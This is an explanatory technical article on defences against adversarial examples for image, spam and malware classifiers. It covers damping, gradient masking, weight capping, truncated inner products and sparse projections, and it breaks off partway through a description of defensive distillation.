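# Reducing a Classifier's Sensitivity to Its Inputs: Damping and Reweighting as Defences against Adversarial Examples

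## What sensitivity, robustness and gradient masking mean

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each possible class. In a neural network, these scores are called logits. A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a person, but a neural network labels the second one a yield sign.

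Many defences are based on the idea that if a tiny change to the input flips the prediction, the output must depend too much on something in the input. They reduce that dependence, for instance by flattening activation functions, zeroing activations, rescaling channels (the feature maps inside a convolutional network), penalising slopes during training or capping the weight of each feature. This makes some classifiers harder to fool, but others only appear more robust because the change stops the attack from finding adversarial examples that still exist. Distinguishing these cases requires some definitions and a little algebra.

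### Budgets, access and attacks

An attacker with no limits could paste a photograph of a yield sign over the stop sign, and no classifier should resist that. Every claim of robustness therefore comes with a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) define the attacker's task as finding an input x′ that is within distance ε of the original input x but that the classifier g labels differently, so that g(x′) ≠ g(x). A targeted attack is harder because it must produce one particular wrong label.

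Three norms are commonly used to measure the change to an image. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so a limit of ε lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. The l2 norm is Euclidean distance, which can stay small when many pixels each change a little. The l0 norm is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual l-infinity budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale. These norms only roughly reflect what people see. For example, changing one corner pixel by ε has the same l-infinity size as changing every pixel by ε.

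The attacker's access to the classifier matters as much as the budget. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines the white-box setting as one in which the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. If the defence draws random numbers at test time, the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn. In the black-box setting of Papernot and colleagues, the attacker sees only the label that the classifier returns for each query, but this is enough to mount an attack. The attacker labels a synthetic data set by querying the target, trains a substitute network on it, builds adversarial examples against the substitute and submits them to the target. A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of these examples.

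With the weights in hand, an attacker can compute the input gradient, the derivative of the loss (or of a class score) with respect to each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind. It recomputes the gradient at each step and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the budget. PGD-20 takes 20 steps. AutoAttack is a standard set of gradient-based and gradient-free attacks that needs no tuning. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, with full knowledge of that defence.

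Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under a particular attack within the perturbation budget, so papers should name the attack when they report it. The measured figure is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack within that budget, since a stronger attack may find errors that the tested one missed.

At each step of adversarial training, an attack perturbs the inputs and the network learns from the perturbed versions. The aim is to find weights that minimise the average, over the data, of the largest loss that a perturbation within the budget can cause. The attack approximates that largest loss. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the error rate on FGSM examples at ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

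### Slope at a point and worst case over the budget

The word sensitivity covers two quantities. At a single point it is a slope, which the input gradient gives. Over a whole budget it is a worst case: the largest change in the output f that any allowed perturbation δ can produce,

max |f(x + δ) − f(x)| over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Computing the slope takes one backward pass through the network. An attacker cares about the worst case, but finding it requires searching a region with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

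For a linear score the two are nearly the same thing, so it is the right place to start. Let the score be s(x) = w·x + b, with a positive score meaning one class and a negative score the other. Adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. Under an l-infinity budget each δᵢ lies between −ε and ε, so each product is at most ε|wᵢ|, and the attacker reaches that maximum in every term at once by choosing δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ). The largest possible change is therefore

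ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … ) = ε‖w‖₁,

that is, ε times the l1 norm of the weights. To flip the prediction the change must use up the score itself, which happens when ε‖w‖₁ = |s(x)|. So the distance from x to the decision boundary, in the l-infinity norm, is

|s(x)| / ‖w‖₁.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the same formula for other norms. For an l2 budget, the denominator is the l2 norm of w. With more than two classes, the distance to the boundary with each rival class is the gap between the predicted class's score and the rival's, divided by the norm of the difference between their weight vectors. The smallest of these distances is the one used. Deep networks are not linear, so the DeepFool attack applies the formula to a linear approximation, steps to the estimated boundary and repeats until the label changes.

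Goodfellow and colleagues used the worst-case formula to explain adversarial examples. With n features and an average weight of size m, changing each feature by at most ε can move the score by εmn, which grows with the number of features. For example, an MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If the classifier's weights all have size 0.1 and ε = 0.25, an attacker can move the score by 19.6, while random noise of ±0.25 on every pixel typically moves it by about 0.7 because most of the terms cancel. On a logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s, for which FGSM finds the exact worst case, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at the same ε.

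Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the explanation accounts for the change in the score but not for the score itself. The score w·x also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio of the change to the score stays the same. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, which multiplies the number of features by about 50, and trained a linear support vector machine (another standard linear classifier) at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and fooling either one on 99% of the test digits took a change of roughly 0.16 per pixel. The point about the ratio holds, and the case for damping depends on it, but the experiment does not show that high dimension is harmless for deep networks, whose adversarial perturbations are far smaller.

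### Damping everything by the same factor

A linear classifier with weights w = (3, −1) and no constant term gives the input x = (1, 1) a score of 3 − 1 = 2. The l1 norm of the weights is 4, so the distance to the boundary is 2/4 = 0.5. The attacker reaches the boundary by lowering the first feature by 0.5 and raising the second by 0.5, which gives a score of 1.5 − 1.5 = 0.

Multiplying the score by 0.1 changes the weights to (0.3, −0.1) and the score to 0.2. Every entry of the gradient shrinks tenfold, and so does the worst-case change in the score at every budget. But the distance to the boundary is still 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so the same perturbation reaches it. FGSM still finds that perturbation because it uses only the signs of the gradient, which have not changed.

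Damping makes the classifier's output look much steadier. If the logistic function turns each score into a probability, moving both features by 0.1 in the attacker's direction lowers the original classifier's probability for its predicted class from 88% to 83%, and the damped classifier's from 55% to 54%. An experimenter who measured only this change would report a fivefold improvement, even though the damped classifier is exactly as easy to fool as the original.

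The same trick works on any network, as *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows. A network's Lipschitz constant L is an upper bound on how much its output can change per unit change in its input, anywhere in the input space. Dividing all the logits by L gives a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and the same decision boundary, accuracy and robustness to attack. The paper uses this to answer the objection that networks with a bounded slope cannot express complicated classifiers. It also means that a low slope alone is not evidence of robustness, because any network can be given one by rescaling its logits.

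Damping changes the distance only if it is uneven, and uneven damping can either increase or decrease it. Setting the second weight in the example to zero gives w = (3, 0). At the input (1, 1), the score rises to 3 and the norm falls to 3, so the distance doubles from 0.5 to 1. At the input (0.2, −1), where the second feature supported the prediction, the distance drops from 0.4 to 0.2.

### The argument for damping and its two gaps

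Set out in steps, the reasoning behind most damping defences runs like this:

1. A small change to the input fools the classifier because the output reacts strongly to it.
2. Damping weakens the output's reaction to changes in the input.
3. So the damped classifier is harder to fool.

*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), a survey of attacks and defences, explains that one class of defences arises because most attacks need small perturbations to have large effects. Designers therefore try to make the model less sensitive, estimating its sensitivity from first derivatives and reducing it during training.

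The trouble with "reacts strongly" is that it has no meaning until one says compared with what. The relevant yardstick is the margin, the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. In the tenfold example both premises are true and the conclusion is false, because the damping shrank the margin along with the slope. A defence has to lower the worst-case change relative to the margin. (Proofs of robustness use the same comparison: *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) guarantees a prediction when the margin is large enough for the Lipschitz constant and the budget.)

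Unlike dividing a finished network by ten, damping usually acts during training, so a network that must separate the classes with a limited slope can sometimes learn better features. But networks also have easy ways to restore the old ratio. For example, when Goodfellow and colleagues added adversarial perturbations to hidden layers, networks with unbounded activations made those activations very large, so that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered. A drop in the gradient therefore doesn't show whether a given kind of damping has improved the ratio, which has to be measured separately.

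The other gap is between the slope at a point and the slopes around it. Designers mostly lower the slope at or very near the training inputs, while an attacker moves a finite distance. For a smooth function, the change along a straight path from x to x + δ is the integral of the slope along that path, so a function can be flat at x and still change sharply a short distance away. Under an l-infinity budget of ε, the change is at most ε times the largest l1 norm of the gradient anywhere in the allowed set.

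In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) gives a simple example of gradient masking. The model rounds each input feature up to the nearest of 255 levels per unit, then passes the result to an ordinary undefended network g. The rounding function's derivative is zero except at the edges of its steps, so the model's gradient is zero at almost every input. But the rounding function stays close to the identity function and removes only precision beyond 8 bits, which ordinary image files don't have, so the model is as easy to fool as g.

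Goodfellow criticised CLEVER, a robustness score that estimates the local Lipschitz constant from gradients at many random points near the input. Every sampled gradient on the staircase is zero, so CLEVER rates the model as extremely robust. CLEVER's theory covers only Lipschitz-continuous functions, which a staircase is not, but replacing each jump with a steep, narrow ramp makes it one. The narrower the ramps, the less likely any sample is to land on one. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that the score uses logits, which avoids saturation (a nearly flat output with a derivative close to zero) in a final sigmoid, and that random sampling will probably escape a small region of masked gradients. Both points are reasonable, but logits do not help with sigmoid units that saturate inside the network, which Goodfellow had also raised, and sampling does not help when the function is flat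 nearly everywhere. The reply treats non-differentiable layers such as rounding separately, as the remaining concern.

### Gradient masking

The staircase model is an example of gradient masking, because it has adversarial examples but its gradients are useless for finding them. The term comes from Papernot and colleagues, who applied it to defences that build a model without "useful gradients", for instance by replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier. They objected that these defences hide the directions in which a model is sensitive without removing them, and that an attacker can learn those directions elsewhere.

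Papernot and colleagues tested this on MNIST networks they had trained on FGSM examples. For a network trained at ε = 0.15, FGSM examples at ε = 0.3 succeeded 10.12% of the time when the attacker computed them on the network itself, and 38.54% of the time when computed on a substitute. At ε = 0.4 the figures were 43.29% and 71.25%. The attacker with less information did better, which should not happen if the direct attack makes good use of the gradient. For a network trained at ε = 0.3, transferred examples at ε = 0.3 succeeded only 1.31% of the time. They concluded that training against very small perturbations masks gradients, while training against larger ones gives real protection.

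That second conclusion rested on a one-step attack, and later results make it look too generous. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, compared CIFAR-10 networks under several attacks at a budget of 8/255. These are three of them, with accuracy in per cent:

| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 25 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended WideResNet-28 | 93.0 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
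| Adversarial training with PGD, ε = 8/255 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 |
| Adversarial training with FGSM, ε = 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The FGSM-trained network was more accurate under the FGSM attack than on clean images, but its accuracy fell to zero under PGD. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction. In networks of this kind, the loss rises sharply very close to the image and then falls, so a single full-sized step overshoots the peak and fails to fool the network. The network trained with PGD lost far less accuracy between the weakest attack and the strongest, and its loss climbed slowly along the same direction. The table shows that a good result against one-step attacks is weak evidence of robustness, but it does not overturn the 1.31% figure, because the data set and budget differ from those in the MNIST experiment.

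Some definitions of gradient masking are broader than others. Xu and colleagues describe it as forcing a network to produce near-zero gradients, which makes it almost a synonym for damping. Goodfellow includes any gradient that is useless to an attack, whether it is too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) emphasises direction, describing masking as a local gradient that does not line up usefully with the way to the nearest adversarial example. The broader definition is better because a small gradient can still be useful to an attack, as the tenfold example shows, and a gradient that isn't small can still be masked if it is noisy or points the wrong way.

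A robust classifier can also have gradients that are useful to an attacker. Béthune and colleagues describe an ideal classifier whose score at each input is the Euclidean distance to the decision boundary, with the sign indicating the class. Its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere and points along the shortest route to the boundary, so one step of the right length finds the nearest adversarial example. No other classifier with that boundary is more robust. The attack always succeeds when the budget is large enough to reach the boundary, so the only protection is the distance between the input and the boundary.

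Athalye and colleagues described three ways a defence can spoil gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or because of numerical errors. Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the network or the input at test time, so a gradient from one random draw is a poor guide to the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence repeatedly feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next. The derivative then passes through what is in effect a very deep network and comes out near zero or enormous. Athalye and colleagues reserved the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where a defence's design makes gradient masking inevitable, and found that seven of nine defences at one 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients.

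A defence can obstruct gradient descent in more than one way. The 2024 evaluation of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", a defence with random pre-processing, found a loss surface full of spikes. Fixing the random draw made the surface much smoother, but gradient descent could still get stuck in a significant local minimum.

Gradient masking can also occur in networks that were not trained as a defence. In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) studied networks trained with differential privacy, a method that clips each training example's influence on the weights and adds noise so that the model reveals little about any one example. Earlier work had suggested that some privacy settings also made networks more robust. Boenisch and colleagues attacked such networks on MNIST with PGD at ε = 0.3. On one small convolutional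 network trained with strong noise and loose clipping, the attack's success rate stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%, which they attributed to masked gradients. The success rate did not plateau in this way on a second architecture trained with the same privacy settings.

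## Evening out or capping the influence of each input feature

A spammer trying to get a message past a filter usually changes only a few words, since the message still has to contain the pitch. Malware authors face a similar limit, because an app stops working if they alter it too much. Filters for spam and malware often use binary features, which are 1 if a word or a piece of code is present and 0 if it is absent. A linear filter adds up the weights of the features that are present.

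Capping the weights of a linear spam filter limits how much an attacker can change its score. If no weight is larger than k in absolute value, changing m features moves the score by at most mk. Under a cap of 0.1, a spam message with a score of 2 needs at least 20 changes to reach the decision boundary. A filter that got the same score from a single word would fail as soon as the spammer removed that word. The cap has to be small relative to the score, so damping every weight equally doesn't help, because it lowers the score and the largest weight by the same factor.

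### Robust filters for spam and malware

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) treated the problem as a game in which one player chooses the weights w and the other deletes up to K features from each example by setting them to zero. They built on the support vector machine (SVM), which trains a linear classifier with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x), where y is +1 or −1 depending on the class. This loss is zero only when an example is on the correct side of the boundary and its score, w·x, has a magnitude of at least 1, so shrinking all the weights together can increase the loss.

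Each feature contributes y wⱼxⱼ towards the correct answer, and the most damaging deletion removes the K largest contributions. If sᵢ is their sum for example i, the training problem is to minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ + sᵢ),

where C sets the balance between small weights and few errors. To avoid a loss on an example, the classifier must still reach a score of 1 after losing its K best pieces of evidence. Globerson and Roweis turned this into a quadratic program called FDROP, which standard software can solve for up to about a thousand examples and a thousand features. Unlike a cap, FDROP does not penalise a heavy weight on examples where the feature is absent.

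In a synthetic test with 20 features, one of them much more informative than the rest, the ordinary SVM's error rose as that feature was missing more often from the test data, while FDROP's stayed roughly constant. On twelve pairs of MNIST digits, with only 50 training images per digit, FDROP's error also rose more slowly than the SVM's as up to 150 of the 784 pixels were deleted. On a public spam data set, FDROP beat the SVM even when no features were deleted, possibly because the SVM had overfitted. On a second spam data set, from one author's mailbox, FDROP beat the SVM until about 20 of the 185 features were deleted. Beyond that, both filters did no better than always guessing the more common class.

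These results are weaker evidence of robustness to attackers than FDROP's formulation as a game suggests, because the experiments measured resistance to missing features. FDROP trains against the worst deletion, but the digit experiments deleted pixels at random, and Globerson and Roweis tuned K on held-out data with the same amount of deletion.

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, aimed for even weights, so that a spammer would have to alter more features. Another way to get them is to train many linear classifiers on random subsets of the examples and features, then average their weights. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, replaced these heuristics with an explicit bound. They defined sensitivity as the fall in the score per changed feature and showed that it cannot exceed the largest absolute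 weight. Their classifier, Sec-SVM, minimises the ordinary SVM objective,

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)),

subject to a lower and an upper bound on every weight, where f(x) = w·x + b is the score.

Demontis and colleagues tested the method on Drebin, an Android malware detector that inspects an app without running it. Its features record, for example, whether an app asks for permission to send text messages. The data contained 121,329 benign apps and 5,615 malicious ones, with more than a million features, of which they kept the 10,000 most informative. They chose the bounds using a combination of detection on unmodified apps and detection under simulated attack.

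In the strongest attack, the attacker knows every weight and changes the most heavily weighted features first, removing those that indicate malware and adding missing ones that indicate a benign app. The only restriction is that the attacker can't remove entries from the app's manifest (the file that declares its components and permissions). At a 1% false-positive rate, the ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes. Sec-SVM's fell that far only after fifteen, or 7.5 times as many, which the paper rounds up to about ten. With no attack, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the ordinary SVM.

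This is good evidence, because for a linear classifier with binary features the attack finds the worst case for any given number of changes. It reads the weights directly and does no searching, so gradient masking can't account for the result. The price is that the classifier has to consult many more features, which Demontis and colleagues describe as a trade-off between security and sparsity. (The best cap depends on the setting. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, a 2019 study of Android malware, settled on 0.2 in its own version of Sec-SVM.)

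Capping forces an attacker to change more features, but this may take less effort than the number of features suggests. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that a spammer can write "cash" for "money", or misspell "clearance", without changing the message much. They grouped interchangeable features into classes and let a simulated attacker swap features within a class, which made evasion considerably easier on a collection of Enron emails. Their simplest remedy was to replace each class with one feature that is present whenever any member of the class is. The same reasoning applies to Drebin. If one edit to an app changes ten features, a cap of k lets that edit move the score by up to 10k.

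### Features that an attacker can set to any value

The mk bound also relies on each feature changing by at most 1. An l0 budget sets no such limit, so an attacker can defeat any linear classifier, however low the cap on its weights, by changing one feature with a non-zero weight far enough.

In *Robust Classification Under ℓ₀ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021), Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani replaced the sum w·x with a non-linear alternative, the truncated inner product. The classifier multiplies each weight by its feature, sorts the products, discards the k largest and the k smallest, and adds up the rest. Truncation discards the strongest evidence at test time, whereas FDROP is designed to withstand an attacker who removes it.

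Suppose the five products are 3, 2, 1, 1 and −1, and the attacker may change one feature. The ordinary score is 6. With k = 1, truncation discards the 3 and the −1, leaving a score of 4. If the attacker turns the 3 into −1,000, the ordinary score drops to −997. The truncated classifier discards the −1,000 and the 2, leaving 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so its prediction doesn't change. No other change to a single product would lower the truncated score further. In general, altering k of the d products shifts the sorted list by at most k places, so the truncated score can't fall below the sum of the d − 2k smallest original products.

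Truncation discards useful evidence even when there is no attack, so it works best when many features carry the same information. The full method, FilTrun, first filters the input to remove what *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ₀-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2024) calls the non-robust coordinates. The 2021 paper proved FilTrun asymptotically optimal for two classes of normally distributed data whose features vary independently within each class.

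Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, proved a related result for truncated linear classifiers with optimised weights. As the number of features d grows, the number of changes such a classifier can tolerate at a given error rate grows as nearly the same power of d as the number the best possible classifier can tolerate. The two numbers could still differ by, say, a logarithmic factor, which could matter for an image with a few thousand pixels.

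Beliaev and colleagues then put truncated inner products in the first layer of neural networks and trained them adversarially. For both training and testing they used Sparse-RS, an attack that searches randomly for a set of pixels to change, using only the network's outputs. On MNIST and CIFAR images, they reported that adversarial training alone failed against l0 attacks, but combining it with truncation worked well. Masked gradients can't explain that difference, since Sparse-RS doesn't use gradients. However, a random search can miss adversarial examples, and the networks had trained against the same kind of search.

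### How the norm decides between spreading and concentrating

Image classifiers usually face a different attacker, who can change every pixel a little. Spreading the weight across the input features can make a classifier more vulnerable to that attacker.

A linear classifier with 100 features might give every feature a weight of 0.1, while another with the same features might give a single feature a weight of 1 and ignore the rest. Both weight vectors have an l2 norm of 1, so if both classifiers give some input a score of 1, their margins are equal.

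| | 100 weights of 0.1 | One weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in score from altering one feature by 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Features to alter by 1 before the score reaches zero | 10 | 1 |
| l2 distance to the boundary | 1 | 1 |
| l1 norm of the weights | 10 | 1 |
| l-infinity distance to the boundary | 0.1 | 1 |

The last row is the score divided by the l1 norm, as in the linear formula for an l-infinity budget. Spreading the weight makes the classifier ten times harder to fool by altering whole features, but ten times easier to fool by changing every feature slightly. Under an l2 budget, spreading the weight makes no difference.

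Equal margins are an assumption, and on real data spreading the weights can make the margin larger or smaller. If all 100 features equal +1 for one class and −1 for the other, the even weights give a score of 10. The l-infinity distance is then 10/10 = 1, the same as for the single weight, so with such redundant evidence, spreading does not reduce l-infinity robustness and still helps against an attacker who alters a few features. If only one feature carries information and the other 99 are noise with an average of zero, the even weights give an average score of 0.1, and the l-infinity distance based on that score is only 0.01.

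### Equalising sensitivity across pixels

In a deep network the influence of a pixel changes from image to image, so there is no fixed weight to cap. Bender, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, worked with the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels. They used Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are random draws from a learned distribution, and computed the gradient for about ten draws per image. Dividing each gradient by its l2 norm leaves a direction u of length 1, and they added three penalties on u to the training loss:

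- The mean penalty averages u over the draws and penalises the squared length of the average.
- The variance penalty pushes every pixel's entry in u towards the same variance across draws.
- The non-sparse penalty rewards a large l1 norm of u, which spreads the gradient over more pixels.

The 100-feature example suggests a problem with the non-sparse penalty. To first order, the worst change under an l-infinity budget is ε times the l2 norm of the gradient times the l1 norm of u. The penalty increases the l1 norm of u, which can be as large as √784 = 28 on MNIST. This should make l-infinity attacks stronger unless the gradient shrinks relative to the margin, and a penalty on u alone does not ensure that it will. A separate concern is that the mean penalty favours gradients that disagree from one draw to the next, which are hard for an attack to follow.

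These are the accuracies, in per cent, that Bender and colleagues reported on MNIST at an l-infinity budget of 0.3. The transferred examples came from a public collection built using other networks. "Precomputed examples" means that the training data included adversarial examples made in advance against an ordinary network.

| Network | FGSM | PGD | Transferred examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 36.8 | 2.6 | 57.8 |
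| Bayesian, no penalties | 55.2 | 0.9 | 56.4 |
| Bayesian, mean penalty | 93.0 | 55.2 | 60.1 |
| Bayesian, all three penalties | 97.2 | 95.8 | 59.8 |
| Bayesian, precomputed examples only | 40.0 | 2.1 | 93.6 |
| Bayesian, all three penalties and precomputed examples | 97.4 | 94.5 | 90.6 |

With all three penalties, accuracy under PGD rose to 95.8%, but accuracy on examples built without access to the network was only 59.8%, about the same as for the ordinary network. Bender and colleagues suspected that the penalties were partly hiding the gradients, and suggested that the precomputed examples fixed this. The table doesn't support that suggestion very well. Adding the penalties to the precomputed examples raised accuracy from 40.0% to 97.4% under FGSM and from 2.1% to 94.5% under PGD, but lowered it from 93.6% to 90.6% on transferred examples. In that comparison, the penalties helped only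 against attacks that follow the network's own gradient, which are the attacks that hidden gradients would obstruct.

On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.03, the mean and non-sparse penalties raised accuracy under PGD from 5.6% to 47.7%. Bender and colleagues concluded that these networks did not have hidden gradients, because the direct attack was stronger than transferred examples, which left accuracy at 55.2%. But an ordinary network scored 58.0% on the same transferred examples. With precomputed examples added to training, accuracy was 73.2% at a budget of 0.015 and 73.0% at 0.07. Over the same range, a Bayesian network from earlier work, trained against fresh attacks throughout, fell from 68.7% to 18.6%. A budget more than four times as large should give an attack many more ways to succeed, so the nearly constant accuracy suggests that the attack had stopped making progress. Accuracy was also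 nearly constant, though lower, for the network trained on precomputed examples without penalties, so the penalties are probably not the cause.

Bender and colleagues ran standard FGSM and PGD with the same number of random draws as in training, but did not report an adaptive attack. An obvious adaptive attack would average the gradient over many more draws to counter the disagreement that the mean penalty encourages.

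### Limiting the contribution of single neurons

Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, applied the idea to neurons inside the network. They measured a neuron's sensitivity on a given input by the smallest change in its output that flips the prediction, so a smaller value means a more sensitive neuron. For neurons that feed directly into the logits, this value is the gap between the two class scores divided by the difference between the neuron's weights for those classes. This is the same margin-to-weight ratio used for the spam filter, but with learned features instead of words.

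The researchers had hoped to remove the sensitive neurons, but pruning the most sensitive 20% lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. Pruning nearly half of the neurons, starting from the least sensitive, made almost no difference. This makes sense if the network relies on its sensitive neurons to classify at all, because removing them then also reduces the margin.

Suri and Evans then tried training the network to make its most sensitive neuron less sensitive. Optimising this sensitivity directly can fail because training can inflate the logits or shrink the weights instead. Uniform damping fails because of the same kind of rescaling. They settled on two penalties, one on the largest differences between a neuron's weights for the correct class and for the other classes, and one on the largest relative contributions of single neurons to the logits on a given input.

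They attacked the result with PGD, using 100 steps and 20 restarts, and with their own neuron attack, which picks one sensitive neuron and searches for an image that produces the output the network would give if that neuron changed just enough to flip the prediction. The 16-neuron version repeats this for the 16 most sensitive neurons and succeeds if any attempt does. The table gives results in per cent on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

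| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD success | 16-neuron attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Adversarial training, l2 | 86.7 | 71.2 | 66.7 |
| Adversarial training, l-infinity | 78.3 | 50.7 | 47.9 |
| Neuron-sensitivity penalties | 92.9 | 49.5 | 66.9 |

Under PGD, the penalties match l-infinity adversarial training with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and Suri and Evans claimed higher robustness against l-infinity attacks on this basis. The neuron attack reverses the ranking. It does no better than PGD on the other three networks, as one would expect from an attack that aims at one neuron at a time, but its success rate on the penalised network is 17 percentage points higher than PGD's. Even the four-neuron version (56.9%) beats PGD there. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples that a more restricted attack could find, which is a symptom of gradient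 masking.

Another symptom, which Suri and Evans reported themselves, is that adversarial examples built on a standard network transferred to the penalised one at a high rate. They called this peculiar and suspected that the two networks had similar decision boundaries. If so, most of the apparent protection comes from making adversarial examples harder for PGD to find. The neuron attack comes closest to an adaptive attack on this defence, since it targets the quantity that the training suppresses, but Suri and Evans did not tune it to the penalties. Its 66.9% success rate is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

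### Sparse projections and feature selection

If spreading weight across many input features makes a classifier more vulnerable to l-infinity attacks, concentrating it on fewer should help. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) tested this in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* by changing only the classifier's first step. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises an image as a set of weighted sums of its pixels, usually with some weight on every pixel. A sparse version keeps only about 5% of those weights. A small neural network then classified each image from the resulting 100 to 200 sums.

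The linear formula gives a rough idea of what to expect. A component of length 1 spread evenly over 784 pixels has an l1 norm of 28, while one that uses only 39 pixels has an l1 norm of at most about 6. Steunou and colleagues applied the same formula to a linear classifier on top of the projection, and note that a sparse projection improves the resulting guarantee only if it preserves the margin.

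On MNIST under FGSM at an l-infinity budget of 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At 0.2, accuracy was close to chance with ordinary PCA and around 70% with sparse PCA. Sparse PCA also held up better under PGD and in telling aeroplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10 images. Both kinds of classifier had nearly the same accuracy on clean images.

The advantage was largest for l-infinity attacks, as the formula predicts. It was smaller under l2 budgets, and the paper's explanation for it doesn't hold there. Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity lowers a bound on how much the projection can stretch a perturbation. But ordinary PCA uses perpendicular components of length 1, so it never stretches a perturbation. Sparse components of length 1 need not be perpendicular, and they can't do better on that bound.

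Sparse PCA had only a slight advantage over PCA under Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses only the network's output. The gradient-based attacks may have exaggerated the difference, or Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per image, may have been too weak to show how vulnerable the PCA classifier is. Steunou and colleagues did not try an l0 attack, against which concentrated weights should be a disadvantage.

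The spam experiments suggest the same. Li and Vorobeychik trained four kinds of classifier on the Enron emails, using between 5 and 1,000 of the most informative features. Without an attacker, the error stopped falling at a moderate number of features. When an attacker altered words to evade the filter, the best number of features tended to be higher. A spammer has fewer words to change when the filter relies on a short list.

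*On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) compared four ways of reducing the number of features, across five kinds of classifier, on malware data with more than 260 features. Selecting features by their measured importance to the prediction usually reduced the damage from attacks, while PCA and repeatedly removing the least important feature often increased it. PCA did particularly badly with a nearest-neighbour classifier.

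Most of these attacks tampered with the training data, which is a different problem. The one that altered only the test inputs added the same number to every feature. In a linear classifier, adding ε to every feature changes the score by ε times the sum of the weights, so positive and negative weights cancel. An attacker who can choose the sign of each change can avoid this cancellation. With 50 weights of 0.1 and 50 of −0.1, adding ε to every feature leaves the score unchanged, but adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting it where the weight is negative raises the score by 10ε.

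## Damping outputs through temperature and saturated activations

Designers can also damp a classifier where it turns sums into outputs, because the final softmax and many activation functions can saturate. A saturated network gives almost the same output when the image changes a little, but the decision boundary may be as close to the image as before.

### Defensive distillation

Researchers first used distillation to compress a large network into a smaller one that learns to reproduce its probabilities. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence with two networks of the same size. The method relies on a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit z by T before computing the probabilities:

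pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and higher temperatures pull the probabilities towards equality. For two classes with logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 88% and 12% at T = 1, but 50.5% and 49.5% at T = 100. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels with the softmax at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run this network on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities for every class. These are the soft labels.
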